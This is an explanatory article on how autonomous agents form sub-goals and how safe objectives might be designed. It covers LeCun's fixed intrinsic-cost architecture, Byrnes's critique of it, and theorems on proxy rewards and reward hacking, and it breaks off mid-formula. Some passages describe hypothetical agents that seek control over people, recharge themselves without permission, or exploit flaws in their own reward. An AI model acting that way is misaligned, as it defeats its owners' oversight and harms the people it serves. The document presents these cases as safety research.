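# Self-Generated Sub-Goals and the Design of Safe Objectives for Autonomous Agents

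## What an objective function does inside an agent

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person approving each step. Engineers build or train the agent around an objective function, a quantity that its actions should make as large or as small as possible. A thermostat has a very simple objective, but a robot that does the shopping needs a more demanding one. The robot also has to work out sub-goals, which are intermediate aims that nobody listed for it, such as finding out when the shop closes.

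Sub-goals account for much of what makes capable agents useful and much of what makes them worrying. An agent with a narrow objective has few ways to go wrong but does little of value, while an agent with a broad objective chooses its own means, including some that its designers never considered. Researchers working on safe objectives try to keep the second kind of agent useful while ensuring that the sub-goals it chooses are safe.

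### The parts of an agent

A household robot that keeps a kitchen stocked might have wheels, an arm, a camera and an internet connection. The state of its world at any moment includes what is on the shelves, where the robot is and how much charge its battery holds. Cupboard doors hide part of this state, so the robot works from observations. It takes an action, such as opening a door or placing an order, the state changes, and the cycle repeats. The rule that describes all of the robot's behaviour is called its policy, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines as a mapping from the history so far (all past actions and observations) to probabilities for the next action.

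Whether a policy is a good one depends on the reward, a single number that arrives after each action. Cost is the same signal with the opposite sign, so an agent that minimises cost and an agent that maximises reward are solving the same problem. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, the agent does not simply chase the next reward. It maximises the expected value of the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

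Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

Here t is the present step, each R is the reward at a later step, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. For any γ below 1, the sum stays finite even if the robot runs forever, provided the rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

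The discount rate γ can determine whether a robot adopts a sub-goal that nobody gave it. Suppose a trip to the shop takes four steps, each with a reward of −1 for battery wear, after which the full pantry yields +1 on every step. Staying at home always yields 0. With γ = 0.9, the first four steps subtract about 3.4 and the later ones add about 6.6, so the trip is worth roughly +3.1 and the robot goes. With γ = 0.5, the trip is worth −1.75 and the robot stays at home.

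To do this sum before acting, the robot needs a world model, a learned part that predicts what will follow from an action. Planning means using the world model to compare imagined courses of action before carrying any of them out. No planner can look ahead indefinitely, so many agents also have a critic, or value function, a learned part that predicts the return from a given state. A robot standing at the checkout with a bag of rice has earned nothing yet, but a well-trained critic rates that state highly because a full pantry usually follows. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that in agents of this kind a rise in the predicted return itself acts as a reward, much as an animal will come to work for a signal that has regularly come with food. A critic therefore makes way stations attractive before any planner has named them. (Barto calls this part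 the "adaptive critic" and gives the plain name "critic" to whatever computes the reward. The plain name now usually means the learned predictor.)

During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy, the critic and the world model to increase the return. Afterwards, engineers can freeze all three and let the robot work. A planner still scores each imagined trip against the objective while it acts. A policy that acts without planning no longer needs a reward to be computed, and the objective affects its actions only through the behaviour that training reinforced. Engineers can therefore learn what a planning robot is pursuing by reading its cost function, but they have to test a trained policy, because its cost function shows only what training rewarded.

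### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Papers on objectives use "intrinsic" for at least three different properties, and what is true of one is often false of another.

"Intrinsic" sometimes means built in. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2022) calls a hard-wired part of his proposed agent, which learning cannot change, the "intrinsic cost". The word doesn't refer to location here, since nearly every reward is located inside the machine. Barto stresses that the "agent" of reinforcement learning is only the component that learns from reward. The machinery that computes the reward is outside that component but may well be inside the robot, as an animal's reward system is inside its brain.

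Elsewhere "intrinsic" means generated by the agent's own learning. Following work by Singh and colleagues, the survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) distinguishes extrinsic reward, which depends on resources or goals in the outside world, from intrinsic reward, which derives from the agent's history and its current model of the world. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) treats a reward as extrinsic if it is a fixed function of the environment, regardless of the agent's past experience. By that test, a bonus for opening unfamiliar cupboards is intrinsic, because the same cupboard with the same contents earns less once the robot knows it. Designers use such curiosity rewards to encourage exploration, and according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) they commonly add them to the task reward in a weighted sum.

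The oldest meaning of "intrinsic" is "for its own sake". Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when a person does it because it is interesting or enjoyable. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with two students doing the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and one for the grade. Philosophers use the word in a related way for things that are valuable in themselves and not merely as means.

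These meanings can conflict. If the kitchen robot has a hard-wired cost for an empty pantry, that cost is intrinsic in LeCun's sense but extrinsic in the sense of Singh and colleagues, because it depends on food. Psychologists would agree with Singh and colleagues. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) gives food, water and money as typical extrinsic rewards. Or suppose the designer adds a penalty for a low battery, purely because the robot cannot shop with a dead one. The penalty still counts in its own right in the robot's return, so the robot will go on guarding its battery on days when there is no shopping to do. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for sweetness as a stand-in for nutrition, but they seek sweetness for its own sake.

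None of these labels changes how an agent pursues a reward. According to Barto, the processes that learn and generate behaviour work the same way whether the signal is intrinsic or extrinsic. So the fact that a reward is built in or resembles curiosity is no evidence that maximising it will be harmless.

### Final goals and sub-goals

A final goal is what the objective scores directly. A sub-goal is an intermediate aim the agent adopts along the way, and it is an instrumental goal if the agent pursues it only because it helps to reach something else. One way to tell instrumental goals from final ones is to check whether the agent still pursues them once they no longer help. For example, a robot that shops only to keep the pantry full would stop if groceries were delivered every morning. If it kept shopping, shopping would have become a habit or a goal in itself.

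*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's mission from its goals, since different sets of goals can achieve the same mission. It also separates transient goals, such as a self-driving car's destination, from invariant ones, such as the safety constraints the car must respect throughout the journey. For the kitchen robot, buying rice is a transient goal and keeping away from a lit stove is an invariant one. Designers shouldn't treat the stove rule as another sub-goal, because a planner may drop a sub-goal when it finds a better plan.

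Sub-goals can come from a designer's template, from planning or from learning. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions reinforcement-learning methods that find sub-goals by analysing and clustering the paths an agent has taken. A doorway that every successful run passes through would be a likely sub-goal.

Agents also differ in how much they form their own goals. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) sets out five levels. At level one, a system carries out only the immediate task in its instructions. At level two, it splits an assigned goal into steps from a template, and at level three, it adapts its sub-goals as it works toward an assigned objective. It starts generating its own long-term objectives at level four, and at level five it overrides assigned tasks that conflict with a purpose it has defined for itself. The kitchen robot belongs at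 level three. It can do harm without long-term objectives of its own because it has some freedom in how it pursues the objective it was assigned.

A designer could limit the agent's freedom to choose its own sub-goals by rewarding the steps as well as the result. Reinforcement-learning practitioners mostly advise against this, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. Leike and colleagues also separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, and leave the how to the agent. Leaving sub-goals to the agent is therefore a deliberate and usually sensible choice.

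### A narrow cost and a broad one

In the first, narrow case, the robot's only objective is to minimise its distance in metres from one particular shelf. The best it can do is drive to the shelf and stay there, which leaves the pantry as empty as it was. Its sub-goals are to open the kitchen door and go round the table. The robot is relatively safe because few plans reduce the distance, an engineer could check most of them in an afternoon, and no further action improves the score once the distance is zero. It might still run over the cat's tail, because the objective has no term for the cat.

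A broad cost would instead be 1 for every step on which the pantry is empty and 0 otherwise, with γ close to 1. This gives the robot reason to learn what the household eats, order ahead and compare shops, as its owners wanted. It also gives the robot reason to buy far more than anyone can eat, because each extra sack slightly lowers the chance of running out. Taking a delivery from the neighbour's porch or locking the pantry so that nobody can reach the food would lower the cost too. A human housekeeper would dismiss these ideas without being told to, but the robot's cost function has no term that penalises them.

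The actions available to an agent matter as much as the wording of its objective. Leike and colleagues observe that a single robot arm is more constrained than an agent acting on the internet, and that choosing music gives an agent fewer ways to do damage than cleaning a room. They expect a more competent agent to be more likely to produce surprising behaviour, but also better at staying out of unsafe states.

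An agent's search for ways to meet its objective can produce both the inventive plans people want and the ones they fear. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a research team that asks an advanced system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might welcome a plan to rent computing power and search a wide range of possible remedies. It might be appalled by a plan to build many robotic laboratories that would run experiments quickly and efficiently but badly damage the biosphere. Both plans serve the stated objective, and the team may not have thought of either.

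The designer of the kitchen robot cannot foresee all its sub-goals. If she could, she could have written the plans herself and would have had little need of a planner. So she has to rule out actions by category, and each category includes actions the family needs. A ban on spending money prevents hoarding but also prevents shopping. A limit of one week's food works until a snowstorm closes the roads for two. A ban on locks stops the robot from locking the family out of the pantry, but also from keeping mice out. A penalty strict enough to exclude every bad means also excludes much of what makes the robot useful.

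Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described the problem early on in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the view that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. Checkers programs of the time could already beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training, using tactics nobody had foreseen. In one of his examples, which resembles the overstocked pantry, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped months earlier. Wiener warned that when people cannot interfere with a machine in time, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. He was worried above all about machines too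 fast to correct, so a slow robot that its owner can switch off is a milder case.

He also saw a drawback to restriction. He argued that a slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Wiener offered this as an observation about people, without proof that it holds for machines, and it is too strong as a strict law about objectives. Leike and colleagues sketch a proof that, as long as some acceptable behaviour is possible, there is a reward function whose optimal policies all behave acceptably. But nobody knows how to write that function down, even for a kitchen. Taylor and colleagues divide the research into "value specification", which tries to make intended goals easier to express as objective functions, and "error tolerance", which assumes that the objective will be somewhat wrong and tries to build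 systems that avoid serious harm anyway.

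## An agent driven by a fixed built-in cost

Engineers could write an agent's objective by hand and lock it, but let the agent learn nearly everything about the world. LeCun (2022) proposes such an agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that draws most of its ideas from earlier research. His main aim was a machine that learns as efficiently as an animal, and he wrote only a few sentences about safety. But his design puts the agent's basic drives in one module, which makes it a good test of whether a fixed cost can keep an agent's sub-goals safe.

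### The modules and the planning loop

In this design, the kitchen robot would have six modules. The perception module uses a learned encoder, Enc, to turn camera images x into a representation of the state of the world, s = Enc(x). This representation is a list of numbers that should keep details relevant to the task, such as the missing rice, and leave out others, such as the texture of the carpet. The world model estimates what the camera doesn't capture and predicts the next state, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). It predicts representations because no system can forecast every pixel of a video. LeCun calls this type of encoder and predictor a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

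The cost module computes a single number for each state. LeCun calls this number the state's energy and compares it to discomfort. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and the actor proposes actions. The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the current task.

Planning runs as a loop. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module scores each of them. The actor then revises the sequence to lower the total, and repeats this until it has a cheap plan. The robot carries out only the first action or the first few, looks again and plans afresh. Control engineers have used this method, model-predictive control, for decades. Over a plan of T steps, the quantity to minimise is:

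F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

All the modules are differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change to any action would alter the total. In most reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward comes from the environment, and the agent has to try an action to find out what reward it brings. LeCun's agent can work this out in its world model without risking a real collision.

The cost of a single state has a fixed part and a learned part:

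C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, and each of its terms is a separate drive. TC is the trainable cost, which LeCun also calls the critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so it can change what the agent attends to.

Suppose the robot has two intrinsic terms, one that equals 1 while the pantry is empty and one that measures how far the battery has run down. This example ignores the critic. The robot looks three steps ahead and picks the plan with the lower total. If it stays on its charger, the pantry term is 1 in all three states and the battery term is 0, so the total is 3. If it goes shopping, the pantry term is 1, 1 and 0 and the battery term is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With both weights at 1, the total for shopping is 2.6, so the robot goes. If the configurator doubles the battery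 weight, the total for shopping rises to 3.2 and the robot stays, although neither term has changed.

To train the critic, the agent takes an old state from memory and looks up the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later. In the simplest version, the critic learns to predict that later cost by reducing the squared error (IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))², where τ is the time of the old state and δ is the delay. The critic's training targets therefore all come from the fixed cost, but its predictions can still be wrong.

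Planning is slow, and the agent has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore has the agent train a policy to reproduce the actions from successful plans. The policy can then choose actions directly from the current state, without planning. He compares planning to the slow thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in people, and using the policy to the fast thinking.

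### How a plan becomes a set of sub-goals

Step-by-step prediction works for crossing a kitchen but not for a long journey, where small errors add up. LeCun proposes stacking world models. The lower one predicts detailed states over short periods, and the upper one predicts coarse states over longer ones. In his two-level example, the designer's cost C(s2[4]) scores only the coarse state at the end of the plan. The upper level searches for two abstract actions, a2[2] and a2[4], that minimise this cost.

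Each of these abstract actions is a condition that the detailed state should meet by a certain step, rather than a movement. Two more cost terms, C(s[2]) and C(s[4]), measure how far the detailed state is from meeting these conditions, and the lower level searches for movements that reduce those costs. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) used the example of a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top-level cost is the distance to Paris. The plan at that level passes through an airport, so the next level down is given its own cost, the distance to the airport, and reduces it by going down to the street and taking a taxi.

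A sub-goal in this design is therefore a cost function, and the lower level minimises it as it would one written by an engineer. In this case, planning derived "distance to the airport" from the engineer's "distance to Paris". The lower-level cost doesn't record why the airport matters, so if all flights stop, the lower level keeps looking for a taxi until the upper level plans again. LeCun notes that optimising both levels together would work better than passing targets down.

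The configurator can also create sub-goals by changing the weights or giving the critic a temporary target, such as getting a nut onto its screw. LeCun calls it the most mysterious module in his proposal and doesn't say how it would learn to split a complex task into steps. He also describes hierarchical planning as largely unsolved. The parts of the design that would choose the agent's sub-goals are therefore among the least specified.

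### What goes into the fixed cost

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "behavioral collapse" or a drift towards bad behaviour. If training could alter the cost as well as the behaviour, it could make every state score zero, and the agent would have no reason to do anything. He also rules out modification from outside, which protects the agent from tampering but means that an owner who finds a mistake in the cost has to replace the module.

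For a robot, he would include something like pain, triggered by excessive force on the body or by dangerous heat, chemicals or voltage. A low battery would trigger hunger. A legged robot might have a drive to stand up and walk. Curiosity, and a drive to have visible effects on the world, would expose the world model to more varied situations. The social drives would make human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. He would also make energy high when the agent is wielding dangerous tools. He prefers specifying drives to programming behaviour because a preset behaviour can fail when circumstances change, whereas an agent with an objective can find another way to meet it.

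Locking the intrinsic cost keeps the functions IC₁ to ICₖ the same, but the encoder that supplies their input still learns, as do the critic and the world model. The configurator also sets the weights, and a weight of zero would switch a drive off. LeCun suggests that the configurator should only reweight the intrinsic cost, because more complex changes could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails".

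### Guardrails and the case for safety

Guardrails, previously mentioned only in passing, had become central by the 2024 lecture. LeCun now divided the objective into a task cost, which measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs, which are immutable terms meant to ensure safety. The planner applies the guardrails to every state along the predicted trajectory, and at every level of a hierarchical plan. Checking every state can reveal dangers that the final state does not show, such as a robot carrying a knife past a child's face before putting it away in a drawer. Guardrails at every level also catch a bad sub-goal before the lower level starts to pursue it.

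LeCun concluded that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction". In his design, the planner applies the guardrails each time it compares plans. He contrasted this with large language models, whose makers rely on fine-tuning, a further round of training, to make them behave well.

But the diagram alone does not establish that conclusion, for three reasons. First, if a guardrail is one term in a weighted sum, a big enough gain on the task can outweigh it. Second, the guardrail scores predicted states, so it cannot catch an accident that the world model fails to predict. In the lecture, LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans in uncertain regions among the unsolved problems. Third, once the agent has turned a plan into a habit, it acts without using the world model or the cost, according to the 2022 paper. A habit learned from safe plans will usually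 be safe too, but no guardrail checks it in a new situation unless designers add a monitor.

In August 2025, LeCun responded on LinkedIn to Geoffrey Hinton, who had just urged researchers to build machines with nurturing instincts so that a superintelligent system would look after people as a mother looks after her child. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own approach. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, he wanted engineers to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails", the two main ones being submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* also quotes some of the simple rules he would add, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially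 while holding a kitchen knife.

LeCun understated his disagreement with Hinton, who had argued in the same speech that trying to keep machines permanently subservient would fail. Some of LeCun's guardrails are much harder to implement than others. An engineer can write the knife rule in terms of distances and speeds, given a reliable detector for people and knives. Submission requires the robot to identify whose wishes count and what those wishes are, and empathy requires it to recognise how people feel.

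LeCun has since left Meta to pursue the design at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). Fortune (2025) reported that he would be executive chairman and that Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health-technology company Nabla, would be chief executive. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the Paris company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. In September, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, but has disclosed no product plans. The case for safety by construction therefore still rests on the design, since there is no deployed agent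 to test it.

### Byrnes's critique

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) accepts much of LeCun's architecture and shares his interest in building brain-like AI. He asks what code should go into the intrinsic cost module. He argues that some of the drives LeCun lists would work against human control, and that nobody knows how to write the ones that are supposed to make the agent kind.

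A robot with a hunger term has reason to avoid a flat battery. If its world model predicts that people might decline to recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by charming them or by gaining the ability to recharge itself without permission. The same goes for pain, because people might cause it or fail to prevent it. A curious agent might predict that its owners will run out of interesting things for it to do, so it would also gain by not having to ask them for activities. Each of these drives can produce control over people as a sub-goal, even though none is defined in terms of power.

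Byrnes thinks deleting the three drives would not solve the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful aims such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives. Treating the machines well would not be enough either. People with hunger, pain and curiosity can make excellent colleagues, but most of them also have friendly and norm-following motives. A person without such motives may cooperate only while it benefits them.

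The strength of these incentives depends on details that LeCun leaves open. The kitchen robot in the example plans only three steps ahead, too few to plan how to take control of its electricity supply, although a good critic could let it account for later consequences. Byrnes's argument applies more strongly to the agents both men have in mind, which would plan over long periods and understand people well enough to predict their actions.

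The social drives are harder to assess because LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes supplies a plausible way to build them. The robot records video as it moves around. Paid raters score the frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether the robot is with people, whether those people are feeling joy, whether someone is praising it and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers combine the scores into a weighted average, in which pain lowers the total, and train a neural network to predict this average for new frames. They then freeze the network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and put it into the intrinsic cost.

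Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips until they deliriously thank it for continuing. The robot has company, and the people show joy, praise it and feel no pain, so the frozen model could assign this scene a nearly perfect score. Byrnes offers the scene as one of countless cases the model would get wrong, not as a forecast.

Both the frozen model and the critic also have to work out of distribution, that is, in situations unlike those they were trained on. The model, trained on frames that people had labelled, must score whatever the robot sees later, and the critic, trained on costs the robot had already experienced, must estimate the cost of plans that no robot has tried. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the other, since a flawless score for kindness would not help if the critic misjudged which plans lead to kind outcomes.

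This agent would look for unfamiliar inputs, whereas ordinary classifiers meet them by chance. In another of Byrnes's examples, a robot finds that films of happy people lower its cost, starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures lower the cost further. The textures are adversarial examples, inputs that exploit a quirk of a neural network to get an extreme output, and here the network is inside the robot itself. The critic has the same weakness. If it wrongly rates one strange plan as wonderful, a planner that searches widely enough will tend to find that plan and choose it. LeCun's planner is well suited to finding such plans because it can follow the gradient of the cost back to its own actions, which is much the same calculation researchers use to construct adversarial images.

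Engineers could penalise plans that look unfamiliar. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. He thinks kind machines are possible in principle, because most people have kind impulses and some mechanism in the brain must produce them. He guesses that the brain's counterpart to the intrinsic cost would fill hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but nobody yet knows what that pseudocode would contain.

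His arguments show that LeCun has given no good reason to expect a safe agent, and that several of the drives LeCun proposes would push it toward unsafe behavior. How strongly they would push depends on weights, planning horizons and training that nobody has specified, so the arguments don't establish his claim in the comments that LeCun's outline would almost certainly lead to AIs that want to kill us.

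### Representations instead of pixels

The first commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the intrinsic cost receives the latent variables of the perception module and world model, not raw video. These variables are the learned numbers those modules use to represent a scene. The objection is correct about the design, since LeCun states that the input is a perceived or predicted state. Byrnes replied that he had considered this reading but hadn't been sure of it.

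The change helps with the film example. An encoder that captures what is happening in the scene should represent a screen showing happy people differently from happy people in the room, and it should discard odd textures as irrelevant detail. A misleading input can then lower the cost only if the encoder fails to filter it out. The change does much less for the heroin example, where the robot would represent the scene accurately. The people really do praise the robot and feel pleasure, so the fault lies in what the designers chose to score.

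Byrnes replied that raters can judge a video frame, but the cost now needs labels for internal representations that people cannot read. Suppose someone feels physically well but is in mental distress. The right score may depend on which of these facts the robot's representation captures, and engineers would have to interpret the network to find out. The representations will also change as the agent keeps learning. A pattern of numbers that meant "person in pain" when the cost was frozen may later mean something else, but the cost will still score it the same way.

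Another commenter proposed separate networks to translate the representations into text that people can check. He also suggested thinking of immutability as very slow learning. Engineers would update the intrinsic cost cautiously between versions of the agent, and slow learning in the upper levels of the world model so that the cost, the critic and human understanding could keep up. He thought those levels might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. This would reduce the drift but sacrifice much of the rapid learning that LeCun designed the agent to achieve.

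None of these replies addresses the critic's problem of having to assess new plans from old experience. An agent can also leave the cost function unchanged but control its inputs. One commenter pointed out that people sometimes avoid learning about the harm they cause. Similarly, a robot whose cost rises when it perceives human pain could lower that cost by relieving the pain or by moving to where it can't perceive it.

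### Safety as ordinary engineering

LeCun regards problems like these as normal for a technology that nobody has built yet. In a June 2023 talk reported in *Fortune* (Taylor, 2023), he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers had not yet invented the turbojet, and they later made it extremely reliable. In his Harvard lecture, he proposed solving alignment by trial and error in sandboxes, closed test environments where failures do little damage. He also compared writing objectives for machines to making laws, which societies have long done for people and for organisations more capable than any one person.

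Parts of his architecture suit this approach. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an independent analysis, points out that the agent plans explicitly. If engineers can decode its predicted states, they can read a plan before the agent acts on it and stop any plan that contains a catastrophe. The analysis compares this work to developing self-driving cars, where engineers understand each component but need extensive testing to see how the components interact. It also warns that the world model or the configurator might learn hidden policies during training, which would make the agent's plans a less reliable guide to its behavior. In a comment on the analysis, Byrnes wrote that interpretation looked extraordinarily hard in this design, though even harder in the alternatives.

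The turbojet comparison fits the low-level guardrails well. Engineers can give the robot a rubber knife and a room full of dummies, count the times it swings its arm too close and correct the rule. The comparison fits the social drives less well, because a planner that minimises a flawed empathy score searches for flaws in its own measure of performance, which a turbojet doesn't do. More computing power makes that search more thorough. Byrnes adds that even a failure engineers could reproduce at will would be hard to patch, since nobody knows how to make neural networks robust against inputs chosen to fool them. A sandbox would reveal some of these failures, but only those that result from plans the agent can form and carry out inside it.

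The two men also disagree about timing. LeCun's turbojet comparison implies that safety work can proceed alongside the invention. Byrnes compares the project to breeding a new intelligent species and only later asking whether it will care about people. He thinks researchers should settle that question before continuing with the rest, because a solution may take a long time to find or may not exist, and because a published recipe for a capable but callous agent cannot be withdrawn. By the 2024 lecture, LeCun and his colleagues had trained JEPA models on images and video, but he still listed learning the cost modules among the "Problems to Solve".

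## Errors in the cost function and in what the agent learns from it

An agent can pursue the wrong thing because its designers wrote a cost function that leaves out something people value, or because it learned to pursue something else from a good cost function. In LeCun's design, the first error would be in the intrinsic cost and the second in the critic. Correcting one error can make the other worse, so designers need to know which one they are dealing with.

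### An objective that leaves something out

Suppose the kitchen robot has ten units of effort to divide between supplies, x, and cleanliness, y. The family values both, and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. A simple formula with this property is:

U = ln x + ln y

Here U is the true value to the family and ln is the natural logarithm. The robot's cost function depends only on supplies, so its score rises whenever it moves effort from cleaning to shopping.

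| Supplies x | Cleanliness y | Robot's score | True value U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

When a robot starts with bare shelves in a spotless kitchen, its score and the true value rise together until it reaches the even split. After that, the score keeps rising while the true value falls faster and faster. The last step in the table adds 0.09 to the score and lowers the true value by 2.29. An owner who had watched only the early part would have thought the cost function was well chosen.

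Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and the robot receives a proxy, a stand-in objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources. A robot that keeps optimising a fixed proxy will eventually push the true value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states that are at least as good as any given level must form a compact set.) Diminishing returns usually ensure this. Second, some attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough to bring the true value that low.

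In the kitchen, the amount of harm depends on that second condition. If a weekly cleaner kept y from dropping below 1, the true value could never fall below 2.20, whatever the robot did. It can fall below zero only if y can drop to about 0.1. Many everyday systems have such lower limits because other people look after whatever the objective omits. The theorem applies fully to an agent powerful enough to overcome those limits.

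Choosing the proxy more cleverly does not help in the long run. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a recommender system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tried every pair of these attributes as the system's proxy, and in each case optimisation eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

Changing the proxy along the way does help. At (9, 1), a little more effort on cleaning is worth nine times as much to the family as the same effort on supplies, so a sensible owner would now give the robot a cost for dirt. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an owner who keeps switching to the attributes that currently matter most can make steady gains. Their proof requires that the robot waste nothing and change the world slowly enough for the owner to react. If the robot might destroy a lot of one thing for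 a tiny gain in another, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off immediately.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Some omissions from a reward function are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, nothing goes wrong, because whenever one set of rooms scores higher than another, it is worth at least as much to her. If she rewards it only for the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two together are worth twice as much to her.

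Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and unhackable if no such switch exists. An unhackable proxy rules out specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not want.

The proxy in this example is harmless only if the robot makes all-or-nothing choices. Suppose the robot can also randomize its choices. Under one policy, it cleans only the attic. Under another, it always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the bedroom one day in ten. The attic policy is worth 1 to the owner and the kitchen policy is worth 1.1 on average, but the proxy scores them 1 and 0.1. The proxy is now hackable, because switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy score while leaving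 the owner worse off.

The same result holds in every environment that Skalse and colleagues consider. Once an agent may choose among all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward or gives them all the same score. An unhackable proxy therefore either fails to simplify the true reward or gives the agent nothing to learn from. Considering only policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, does not help.

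If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails if the policies differ in too simple a way. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can agree with the true reward, reverse it or rank the policies equally, so no useful simplification is possible. The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an inaccurate world model, even if they choose from a finite list of policies. This is a problem for planners like LeCun's, which rely on a world model.

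Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward covering only one task will invariably be hackable when considered as a stand-in for everything people value, though designers often hope that such a narrow reward will be safe. For example, the cost function of the robot that only minimises its distance to a shelf doesn't prevent serious harm, and the robot is fairly safe only because it can do so little.

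However, a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked, because the definition covers any reward that ranks two policies in the wrong order, even if no training process would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues note that a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this doesn't matter because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five of them.

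Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as the agent's current behaviour, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a household that now spends between one and four units on supplies, x and U rise together, so x looks like a good proxy. It is still hackable by this definition, because a robot that maximises x leaves the family far worse off than before.

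### How much information a safe objective needs

Neither of these results distinguishes minor harm from catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to do so by comparing an agent's performance with two baselines. In the first, the agent acts without knowing anything about the world or its designer's wishes. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and leaves the world roughly as good as it was. In the second, a highly capable agent understands the world but pursues an arbitrary objective, and may rearrange everything to achieve it. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two levels.

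Their main theorem concerns objectives that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist. It gives a minimum for the amount of information about people's true preferences that the objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

bits needed ≥ D / p

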